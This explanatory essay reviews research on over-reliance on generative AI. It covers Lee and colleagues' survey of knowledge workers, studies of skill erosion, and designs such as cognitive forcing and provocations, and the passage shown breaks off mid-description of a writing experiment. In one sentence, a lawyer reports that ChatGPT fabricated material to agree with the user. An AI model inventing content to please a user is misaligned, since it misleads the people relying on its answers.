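# Hao-Ping Lee's study of AI and critical thinking, and the problem of over-reliance on AI

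## What did Lee's survey find, and does it show over-reliance?

Hao-Ping (Hank) Lee is a doctoral student in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University who works mainly on privacy. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, he and six co-authors at Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people such as programmers, lawyers and teachers whose jobs consist mainly of handling information (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). They asked how these workers think when they use generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images on request. The paper appeared at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

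Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers who were more confident in themselves reported more. Whether these findings show over-reliance depends on what the term means, and researchers define it fairly exactly.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. In the definitions they adopt, over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. Microsoft's *Appropriate reliance on Generative AI* (2024) applies the same standard to generative AI.

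*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who under-relies on an AI system by rejecting its accurate diagnosis. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis is over-relying, and one who accepts the accurate diagnoses and catches the wrong ones is relying appropriately.

Automation bias is one possible cause of over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Suppose a lab result on the doctor's desk contradicts the AI's diagnosis. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, would call it weak automation bias if the doctor never looks at the result, and strong if the doctor reads it and follows the AI anyway. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*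 (2025), uses the term more loosely to cover "automatically relying or over-relying" on AI output, including output that happens to be right.

Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results without judging any of its output.

### How the survey worked

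People who use generative AI tend to produce less varied results on a given task than people who work without it, and some researchers interpret this as a decline in critical thinking. Lee and colleagues considered variety a flawed proxy for critical thinking, because someone who keeps an AI draft unedited may have weighed it carefully first. So they asked people directly about their thinking.

The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Nearly all of them (97%) used ChatGPT. The survey took 43 minutes on average and paid £10. Each participant described three real tasks, if possible one in which the AI created something, one in which it supplied information and one in which it gave advice. After removing vague and duplicate answers, they had 936 examples.

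For each example, participants first rated whether AI had changed the effort that six mental activities took, on a five-point scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort". The activities, taken from Bloom's taxonomy, a widely used classification of learning goals, were recalling facts, organising ideas, solving problems, breaking a problem down, putting ideas together, and evaluating. Participants then answered a yes/no question on whether they had done any reflective or critical thinking during the task, with space to explain their answer. Finally, they rated from 1 to 5 their confidence that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate what the AI produced.

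The survey measured "critical thinking" by what participants said they did, and they mostly described quality control. For instance, 125 participants described checking output against objective criteria, such as whether code ran or a text met a client's requirements, and 114 described comparing it with outside sources or their own knowledge. Only six mentioned working out their goals before they opened the tool.

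The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + u + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a person reports critical thinking on a task, a is a common baseline, the x's are the ratings and other characteristics, and the b's are the coefficients the model estimates. The term u is a separate baseline for each participant (a "random intercept"), included because one person's three answers are not independent observations. Six similar models, all linear, had the effort ratings as their outcomes.

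### What the workers reported

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59%. Whether they reported it varied significantly with the confidence ratings, but not with the type of task or with age, gender or occupation. The last two columns below show Lee and colleagues' coefficients in more readable terms.

| Rating | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | A 60% chance becomes |
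| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in AI (per point) | −0.69 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Confidence in self (per point) | 0.26 | 1.30 | 66% |
| Confidence in evaluation (per point) | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |
| Tendency to reflect on work (per standard deviation) | 0.52 | 1.68 | 72% |
| General trust in generative AI (per standard deviation) | −0.01 | 0.99 | 60% |

The 43% assumes a worker who starts with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking on some task, which is odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. One more point of confidence in AI multiplies the odds by e^−0.69, or about one half, so they fall to 0.75. That is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. A second point would lower it to about 27%, which is a large difference for a five-point scale.

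The other two confidence results are less certain. After the researchers corrected for testing 98 predictors across seven models, confidence in self had a p-value of 0.026 and confidence in evaluation had a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-values for confidence in AI and the tendency to reflect were both below 0.001. General trust in AI had no detectable relation to critical thinking, which is a little surprising. Lee and colleagues suggest that people's reliance varies from task to task, so the task-level ratings already capture whatever general trust would have explained.

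In most examples, participants said the task took less effort with AI. The share ran from 55% for evaluation to 79% for organising ideas (the taxonomy's "comprehension"), with the other four activities between 69% and 76%. Evaluation was also the activity that most often took more effort with AI, in about 16% of examples, compared with 5% for organising ideas. Higher confidence in AI went with lower effort on five of the six activities, but these associations are modest. The largest is −0.23, for evaluation, which means that the effort rating is a bit less than one step lower at the highest level of confidence than at the lowest.

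Participants' explanations suggest that some of their effort moved to checking and adapting the AI's output. A lawyer found that ChatGPT tended to make things up to agree with the user, and had to spend time verifying its legal research by hand. Another participant reported that fitting AI-written code into existing code was more work than writing it would have been. Lee and colleagues describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to integrating the AI's answers, and from executing tasks to "task stewardship", which means guiding and checking the AI's work. They prefer "steward" to "collaborator" or "teammate" because the human remains accountable for the work.

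The survey also collected participants' reasons for not thinking critically and the obstacles they met when they tried. The most common reason was trust in and reliance on the AI, which 83 participants mentioned. Another 55 considered the task trivial, and 44 lacked time. One sales representative, who had to meet a daily quota or risk dismissal, used AI to save time and had little left to think about the result. Among those willing to think critically, 58 had trouble inspecting the output, often because they did not know the subject, and 72 had trouble improving it even when they could see something was wrong. A participant could mention several of these. The counts come from free-text answers, so they include only what participants thought to mention and probably understate how many people each reason applied to.

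### From less critical thinking to over-reliance

Lee and colleagues never checked whether the AI's output was correct. By the definition above, that means they did not measure over-reliance.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a 2025 paper on how people take AI advice, sorts cases by the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. If the person is right at first and the AI is wrong, switching to the AI's answer is over-reliance and keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance. If the person is wrong at first and the AI is right, switching is correct reliance and keeping the first answer is under-reliance. Lee's survey can't identify over-reliance this way because it asked about remembered tasks and recorded neither people's first answers nor whether the AI was right.

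The survey's headline result, a coefficient of −0.69 for confidence in AI, is what one would expect from people who rely on AI well. A worker with excellent judgement might rate the AI 5 out of 5 for polishing an email and 2 out of 5 for finding case law, and so check only the case law. A survey of such workers would find a strong negative coefficient without any over-reliance. But a worker who wrongly rated the AI 5 for case law and filed invented citations would push the coefficient in the same direction, so we can't tell from it whether people are over-relying on AI.

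Lee and colleagues count 83 people who cited trust in AI. One of them had found that ChatGPT usually gives good answers to straightforward factual questions, which is reasonable to learn from experience. Another believed that information from AI tools is always truthful, a mistake that clearly leads to over-reliance. Someone else, who was writing marketing copy, explained that another part of the team handled verification, so the copy was still checked, just not by the person writing it.

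Lee and colleagues write that over-reliance is "not strictly the same problem" as a lack of critical thinking, and give the case of a user who settles for output that is correct but mediocre. People can also over-rely on AI despite thinking hard about an answer, if they accept an error because they lack the knowledge to see it. The 58 participants who had trouble inspecting output are the most likely to have done this.

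It is also unclear whether confidence affected critical thinking or the reverse. Participants rated their confidence after finishing the task and answering the question about critical thinking. Someone who checked the AI's work and found a fabricated source would probably report less confidence in the AI, which would produce a negative link between confidence and checking even though the checking came first. Likewise, someone who has just checked a piece of output may feel more confident about evaluating it. The order of the questions could add to this, because a participant who has just written a justification for not thinking critically has some motive to rate the AI as capable.

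A task's difficulty and stakes could affect both ratings. When a task is easy and low-stakes, people have good reason to be confident in the AI and little reason to reflect. The model included only three broad task types, with no measure of difficulty or stakes. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because an easy task should also raise people's confidence in themselves, and self-confidence was associated with more critical thinking. If ease explained everything, both kinds of confidence should be associated with less critical thinking.

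In the introduction, Lee and colleagues list among their findings that generative AI tools reduce the perceived effort of critical thinking "while also encouraging over-reliance on AI". This causal claim goes too far, because they did not measure over-reliance. They are more careful in the discussion section, where they write, "Our analysis does not establish causation." In the conclusion, they say that AI use "can potentially lead to" over-reliance in the long term. The later wording is the better one to quote. They also warn that unpractised skills may decay and suggest that tools should help users gauge when output is reliable. Both ideas are reasonable, but the survey did not test them.

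Lee and colleagues also note in their limitations section that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less effort spent on critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. So a worker who reported that evaluating took "much less effort" may have evaluated just as much with the AI's help, handed the evaluation over to the AI, skipped it, or meant that the whole task went faster. Lee and colleagues name all four possibilities, but their ratings do not distinguish between them.

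The sample was young and fluent in English. About 72% were under 35, and seven people were 55 or older. Everyone used AI at work every week, so the survey left out workers who had tried these tools and given up on them. Its questions also covered only tasks in which people used AI. The survey therefore couldn't show the most obvious form of under-reliance, which is not using AI where it would have helped.

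It is less clear how much to discount the answers because they are self-reports. Some evidence suggests that people can report on their own critical thinking with some accuracy. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduces a questionnaire about such thinking, and people who scored higher on it verified AI output more often and were more accurate at fact-checking. But that is a purpose-built scale, which its developers validated against behaviour. Lee and colleagues asked one yes/no question, after showing participants examples of what a "yes" might look like. Any reflection at all would count as a "yes", which if anything makes it more notable that participants reported none in 41% of their examples of AI use.

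Experiments with known errors can test whether people accept wrong answers from AI, which the survey could not. In one with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people with more favourable attitudes toward AI were less likely to correct wrong suggestions. That is over-reliance in the strict sense, and it is consistent with Lee's result. The experiment does not confirm the survey, because a general attitude toward AI is not the same as confidence in AI on a given task, but it does make the worrying interpretation of the −0.69 more plausible.

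### A second survey with the same questions

Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, surveyed 645 college students in the United States and 246 in Türkiye. They reused Lee's confidence questions almost word for word and asked a similar yes/no question about critical thinking in academic work. They found no significant direct link between confidence and critical thinking (path coefficient 0.056, p = 0.336).

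This isn't really a test of Lee's finding, though it looks like a failed replication. Akgun and Toker combined the three confidence ratings into one score, but Lee found that the ratings were related to critical thinking in different directions. If confidence in AI lowers the odds of critical thinking while the other two kinds raise them, combining them could easily give a result close to zero. The result would also be close to zero if confidence had nothing to do with critical thinking.

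Akgun and Toker had a statistical reason for combining the ratings. Students who scored high on one tended to score high on the others, and a single underlying factor fitted the answers passably, though the combined scale's reliability was low (0.615, where 0.70 is the usual threshold). Akgun and Toker think the ratings overlapped because the students rated their general tendency, whereas Lee's participants rated their confidence for a specific task they had just described.

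One of Lee's results has some support. Among Lee's knowledge workers, general trust in AI had no correlation with critical thinking, and among the students, the belief that AI is a credible source had almost none (0.027). How the students worked mattered more. Those who substantially reworked the AI's suggestions, or who deliberately divided the work between themselves and the tool, were more likely to report critical thinking.

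Somewhat unexpectedly, students who said the AI's first draft shaped their final work were also slightly more likely to report critical thinking (a correlation of 0.098), perhaps because students who use the tool intensively do more of both. This weakens the case for using low critical thinking as a measure of over-reliance. To test Lee's confidence result properly, a new study would have to keep the three ratings separate, ask about particular tasks, and record whether the AI's answers were right.

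## Does relying on AI erode people's own skills?

Lee's survey did not test whether AI erodes people's skills, although it became widely known for that claim. It measured no skills, and because participants answered it only once, it could not have detected a decline. The paper's introduction has a line about automation leaving people "atrophied and unprepared", and in February 2025 a Fortune headline presented those words as the study's warning about AI.

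In *AI might already be warping our brains*, Berger (2025) correctly attributed the phrase to "past findings", but also wrote that "researchers find" that cognitive abilities can deteriorate without routine use. Many readers would take this for a result of the survey, but Lee and colleagues took it from a 1998 review of skill decay. THE Journal was more careful in *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), which led with the link between confidence and critical thinking.

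Other researchers have since measured skills directly. Their experiments show fairly clearly that people can fail to learn when AI does the work for them. The evidence that people lose skills they already have is weaker.

### Bainbridge's argument

The "atrophied and unprepared" line restates an argument from "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes. Bainbridge observed that designers automate most of a job and leave the operator the parts they could not automate, usually watching the system and stepping in when something goes wrong. The operator no longer practises the skills used in the routine work, but stepping in requires those same skills, often in unusual and difficult situations. Bainbridge concluded that people who work with automation need more training than before.

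Aviation is the best-established example, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Pilots who fly with automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. This is worrying for knowledge workers, whose jobs consist mostly of diagnosing and deciding.

Lee and colleagues extend the argument to critical thinking. Some of their participants skipped it on trivial tasks, which may do no harm in itself. But someone who thinks critically only when the stakes are high gets little practice, and may then do it badly.

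This is plausible, but it assumes that checking a trivial email exercises the same ability as checking a contract, and that people don't get enough practice elsewhere. A lawyer who stops proofreading emails but reads contracts all day probably stays good at checking contracts.

Discussions of AI and skill often confuse three effects. People may do worse just after they lose access to AI, fail to learn something new, or lose an existing ability through lack of practice. Only the last is skill atrophy, also called deskilling.

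### Doing worse just after the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, one group worked through twelve fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other worked alone. The researchers had already given the AI each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups tried the same three problems unaided.

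The second experiment repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows how people did on the final problems, which they attempted without help.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Gap in standard deviations | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
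| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could solve three by copying answers. Exclusions removed about 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. The second experiment fixed this problem with a pretest, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, so 6 points is the better estimate for fractions.

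The researchers treat skipping as a measure of persistence, because wrong answers carried no penalty. They suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working without it starts to feel like too much effort. But the difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment, so the evidence on giving up is less consistent than the evidence on solving problems.

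The way people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group that never had AI. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one because people chose how to use the tool, although the groups had scored similarly on the pretest.

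These findings don't clearly show that skills atrophied. The people without AI had just practised on eleven or twelve fraction problems, while those who copied answers had not, so warming up may explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after removing the AI, and acknowledge that the effect might not last for hours or days. However, they cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates showed lasting deficits after AI-assisted coursework.

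### Failing to learn something new

Software developers regularly have to learn new tools on the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI hinders this learning. The research was done at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The 52 developers in the study had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for running several operations at once in the programming language Python. None had used Trio before. Half could also use a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

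Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The gap, about 0.74 standard deviations, is much larger than the one in Liu's second experiment. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, in one case up to 11 minutes in total.

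Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Twelve people asked conceptual questions, or asked the AI to explain the code it wrote. Their subgroups averaged between 65% and 86% on the quiz, about the same as the developers without AI or higher. Another twelve let the AI write or repair most of their code, and their subgroups averaged between 24% and 39%. The four who handed the whole task to the AI were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes. The four who repeatedly asked the AI to debug their code were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and learned the least.

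These subgroups are tiny, and more motivated developers may have asked better questions. The overall difference between the AI and no-AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. But they also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which gave people little reason to stop and learn. A developer who expects to use Trio for the next year might behave differently.

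The assistant is also outdated as of late 2026, when many developers use agents that write and run code by themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to harm learning more, because people no longer need to think about what to ask, but they did not test this.

### Losing a skill once held

The most cited evidence for true deskilling comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The centres used AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and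 the three months after.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true decline could be small or large. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Nobody randomised the introduction of AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the later period were a little younger, which would lower the detection rate, but also more often male, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result about the same. A bigger concern is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani,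 a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the drop in the detection rate.

The rate also fell much more among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, from 25.2% to 22.4%. By a rough calculation, the five women account for about two-thirds of the overall decline. Their initial rate was unusually high, so some of their decline may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the centres with the highest initial rates.

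A simple loss of unaided skill does not explain another result as easily. On days with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. One would expect a useful detection system to make up for lost skill. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it may be a sign that different patients or a faster pace lowered the rate on all days. The AI may also have made doctors less attentive even while it was running.

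Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. A doctor who is used to seeing suspicious spots marked on the screen might look less hard on a day without markings, and recover after a few weeks of working without AI. That would be closer to what Liu and colleagues found than to atrophy. Testing the doctors again after a long break from AI would help distinguish the two explanations.

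By contrast, at one Japanese centre that used AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, doctors, particularly the high performers, kept getting better at finding adenomas in the rooms without it. This comparison was also observational, and it came from a single centre, so it does not refute the Polish result. But it covered three years, and the three months in the Polish study are a short time to lose a skill built up over decades.

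The clearest case of forgetting comes from automated accounting software that didn't use AI. In a 2018 study described by Scientific American, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila looked at accountants who had used such a system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accountants are knowledge workers, so they are closer to Lee's sample than doctors who perform colonoscopies. But forgetting a procedure may be easier to reverse than losing good judgement.

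### Do the lost skills matter?

Some skills may not be worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a published letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can focus more on the rest, such as inspecting blind spots or deciding what to do about a growth. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

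The argument for letting a skill go is strongest when a person does better with AI than they did alone. The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, where AI raised detection regardless of the doctor's skill. But heise online's *Colonoscopy study* describes a randomised trial in German practices in which experienced gastroenterologists got no measurable benefit. If the German result is typical of experienced doctors, they would gain little from relying on AI and might lose some of their own skill.

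People can also learn from AI. In experiments on writing cover letters, people who only looked at a letter that AI had revised improved their own writing as much as people who practised with the AI tool. One of Lee's participants went through ChatGPT's corrections to an important email one by one, and found that later emails needed fewer corrections. One recruiter interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) was learning from the AI's explanations of complicated formulas. But another used AI to write screening questions on technology they did not understand, and felt they were "just reading from a prompter".

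### What carries over to knowledge workers

Of these experiments, Shen and Tamkin's is the closest to Lee's survey, because it tested working professionals on a realistic task. Its results apply mainly to workers who use AI for something they don't yet know how to do. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish an email in their native language has less to learn. Shen and Tamkin also cite two studies of office tasks and consulting in which people did better with AI but lost the advantage when they worked without it. From their description, these people seem to have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one they already had.

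Liu and colleagues recruited through Prolific, as Lee did, so their participants may be fairly similar to Lee's, but the tasks were different. Nobody's pay depended on solving the fraction problems correctly, and a worker with a client waiting is less likely to skip a problem. The colonoscopy results are the hardest to apply to the work Lee studied, because they concern a visual search task and a non-generative AI system.

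*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 64.2% of the software practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a challenge, though this is their opinion rather than a measurement. The same research gives some reason for optimism. Of 20 practitioners interviewed, 19 said they try to understand unfamiliar work before delegating it to AI, and 15 of them said they do so by asking the AI for explanations. If they really work this way, they resemble the developers who did well on Shen and Tamkin's quiz.

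A longer experiment with professionals would help. Autor (2025) registered one, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, with up to 350 lawyers who draft patents for Google. About two-thirds would get a specialised AI tool for their daily work. All of them would complete drafting and critique tasks at the start and again three months later, and experts would grade the results blind. The trial was due to end in December 2025, but Autor and the other investigators do not appear to have published any results. The trial may not settle the question because, according to the registration, lawyers in the AI group keep the tool during the tests. It would therefore measure how well they draft patents with AI, but not whether they can still do it alone.

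## Can AI tools be designed so that people rely on them appropriately?

AI tools can be designed to encourage appropriate reliance to some extent. In several experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers from an AI when the interface made them think before accepting any answer. But most of this research used simple decisions with a right answer, and there is less evidence for writing and the other open-ended work in Lee's survey. People also often dislike the designs that work best.

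### What Lee and colleagues recommend

Lee and colleagues found that critical thinking varied with people's confidence in the AI and in themselves, so they recommend that tools show users when output is reliable and let them control how much of a task the AI does.

Their other recommendations address the obstacles that participants described. Some participants hadn't thought of checking the output, so a tool could prompt them to. Some lacked motivation. Other participants said they thought critically to develop their skills, so a tool could present critical thinking as a way to do that. Some got stuck when they tried to check or improve an answer, and a tool could help them. Because AI shifts people's work towards verifying information, integrating the AI's answers and stewardship, Lee and colleagues also recommend training in all three.

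Lee and colleagues did not test any of these ideas, and some look more promising than others. Talking about skill development would do little to help the sales representative, who had a daily quota and was short of time. Feedback on reliability could help a lot, but only if the tool can detect its own errors. A tool that marks a false answer as reliable would make over-reliance worse.

### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

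In most experiments, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. About half of the 22 used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

relative AI reliance = (times the person switches to the right advice) / (cases with a wrong first answer and right advice)

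relative self-reliance = (times the person keeps the right answer) / (cases with a right first answer and wrong advice)

Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer in 25 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 20 of them. Their relative AI reliance is 20/25, or 0.8. In another 10 cases, they start with the right answer and the AI is wrong, and they keep it in only 4. Their relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.4. This person usually benefits from the AI's advice when it is right, but also tends to follow it when it is wrong.

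Measuring accuracy alone would hide the problem. The person gained 20 correct answers from the AI and lost 6, a net gain of 14. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would gain 25 and lose 10, a net gain of 15, and so would score slightly higher without using any judgement. Accuracy is still the most common measure in the review, and 16 of the 22 studies report it.

The two ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong, although a shared mistake is probably the hardest kind to notice. Asking for a first answer also makes people think about the problem before they see the AI's advice. Someone who opens ChatGPT at work usually skips that step, so these experiments may understate over-reliance in ordinary use.

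Drafting with generative AI makes reliance difficult to measure for a more basic reason. A worker who asks ChatGPT for a client report often has no draft of their own, so there is no first answer to keep or abandon. There is also no single correct report. The worker might keep one paragraph, rewrite another and ask for a new version of a third. For these reasons, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) conclude in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* that the standard measures do not fit student writing.

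They instead developed a 20-item questionnaire and gave it to 382 undergraduates. It separates habits such as critically evaluating the AI's text from habits such as having the AI do all the writing. This is useful for describing how students work, but like Lee's survey, it doesn't measure whether the text that students accepted was any good.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means adding steps to an interface that make people think before they can accept AI output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for a similar purpose. Lee and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, in which steps such as making people wait for the AI's answer reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. The steps that reduced over-reliance most also tended to frustrate people.

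Raees and Papangelis found mixed results across 22 studies. Seven showed a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five showed a negative influence and six showed no clear effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the methods that helped. Explanations that showed similar examples, or the features behind the AI's advice, made no difference. Showing people how uncertain the AI was also made no difference. This last result comes from a single study, but it is discouraging for Lee's proposal to give feedback on reliability.

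It is hard to know how far these results apply to professionals. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, about a third simulated the AI, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. More of them measured over-reliance (13) than under-reliance (8). This matters because a forcing step could reduce over-reliance by making people distrust the AI even when its advice is correct.

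Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on tasks closer to office work. Many AI tools now show a plan of the steps they will take, and users can accept a bad plan as easily as a bad answer. The researchers gave 214 people recruited through Prolific five writing tasks each, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For every task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had prepared. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans, and each error carried over into the draft.

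Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a forcing step, rated it again and wrote feedback. They counted as over-reliant if they accepted work that contained an error. Each person had one of four versions:

- In the "assumptions" version, they picked a step of the plan and worked out what the AI had assumed.
- In the "what if" version, they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
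- A third group did both exercises.
- The control group just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions group had the lowest rate of over-reliance and the "what if" group had the highest. Only the difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008). So the experiment shows that one forcing step worked better than another, but not that either worked better than a "Proceed" button. Ghosh and colleagues write that the assumptions step "most effectively reduced overreliance", but that claim is stronger than these comparisons support.

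Their appendix makes the result harder to interpret. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw results, but in a model that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, it has the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group.

A coding error may explain the pattern, because the model also reverses the results for the tasks, but the researchers have not confirmed one.

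In the raw results, participants were less accurate on the tasks with planted errors, but in the statistical model they were more accurate on them. If the model predicted mistakes rather than correct answers, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% for the assumptions group and 48% for the control group, which would favour the assumptions step. Until Ghosh and colleagues clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence for or against that step.

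### Critiques beside the output

Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research, a co-author of both Lee's survey and Ghosh's experiment, wants AI tools to challenge their users as well as assist them. Sarkar worries about the sameness of AI-assisted work as well as its errors, because people can lose their own perspective on a problem even when the output is correct.

One way to challenge users is to show a "provocation", a short critique, beside an AI suggestion. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested provocations with 24 spreadsheet users. Half shortlisted charities for grants, and half chose films for a family movie night. The AI suggested criteria for ranking the options, and 12 of the participants also saw a critique of each criterion. For example, when the AI suggested favouring detailed proposals, the critique was that detail does not guarantee success.

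The overall measures showed no significant benefit. Participants who saw provocations produced somewhat more varied shortlists but scored slightly lower on two questionnaires about reflective thinking. With 12 people per group, the study could have missed a real effect in either direction.

The case for provocations therefore depends on what participants said while they worked. One realised that a new charity would not have had time to build a track record. Another wondered how many people had contributed to the films' Rotten Tomatoes scores, and gave those scores less weight. These are good examples of critical thinking, but Drosos and colleagues selected examples that occurred only in the group with provocations. They acknowledge they were invested in the idea, and say they discarded many of their initial themes to guard against bias.

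However, participants who saw provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI could be wrong, averaging 3.08 out of 5 against 4.08 for the others (p = 0.039). Perhaps they felt that the tool had already done the checking. The two questionnaires together had 30 questions, so one or two differences of this size could easily arise by chance. Still, a critique that reassures people would defeat its purpose, so a larger study should check for this effect.

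Lee has since worked on similar tools. In the workshop paper *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that provocations work better when they draw on knowledge of a particular field. They discuss two tools they helped to build. ArtBot talks with people about works of art, and might ask whether knowing that the artist worked during a revolution changes their interpretation. Privy helps people who develop AI products to identify privacy risks, and presents possible remedies as questions instead of a list of solutions.

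Users disagreed about whether the questions were helpful. Some enjoyed them and noticed things they had missed. Experts sometimes found them condescending or redundant, while novices sometimes treated the tools as expert authorities and may have given their suggestions too much weight. Novices need the most help but are the least able to notice a bad question. Von Davier and colleagues suggest adapting the questions to each user's expertise.

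The evidence for field-specific questions is limited. The ArtBot study had 13 participants, and 12 practitioners tried each of two versions of Privy, only one of which used a language model. Von Davier and colleagues did not compare their questions with generic ones such as "Why?", and they say they are speculating when they suggest that generic questions would have worked less well.

### Making people start the work themselves

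ArtBot and Privy also required users to contribute their own thoughts before they got more help. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a much larger experiment at Google DeepMind. The 398 participants each wrote a short essay about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had a standard chatbot that would write text on request.

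A third group used a design called "Engage-to-Unlock". They began with a chatbot that guided them like a tutor, and got the standard chatbot only once their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. A fourth group also began with the tutor, but got the standard chatbot after the same delay as someone in the third group, regardless of what they had written. This was meant to separate the effect of thinking first from the effect of waiting.

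Afterwards, everyone judged eight AI-generated passages about the same sources without any AI help. Four of the passages contained errors.

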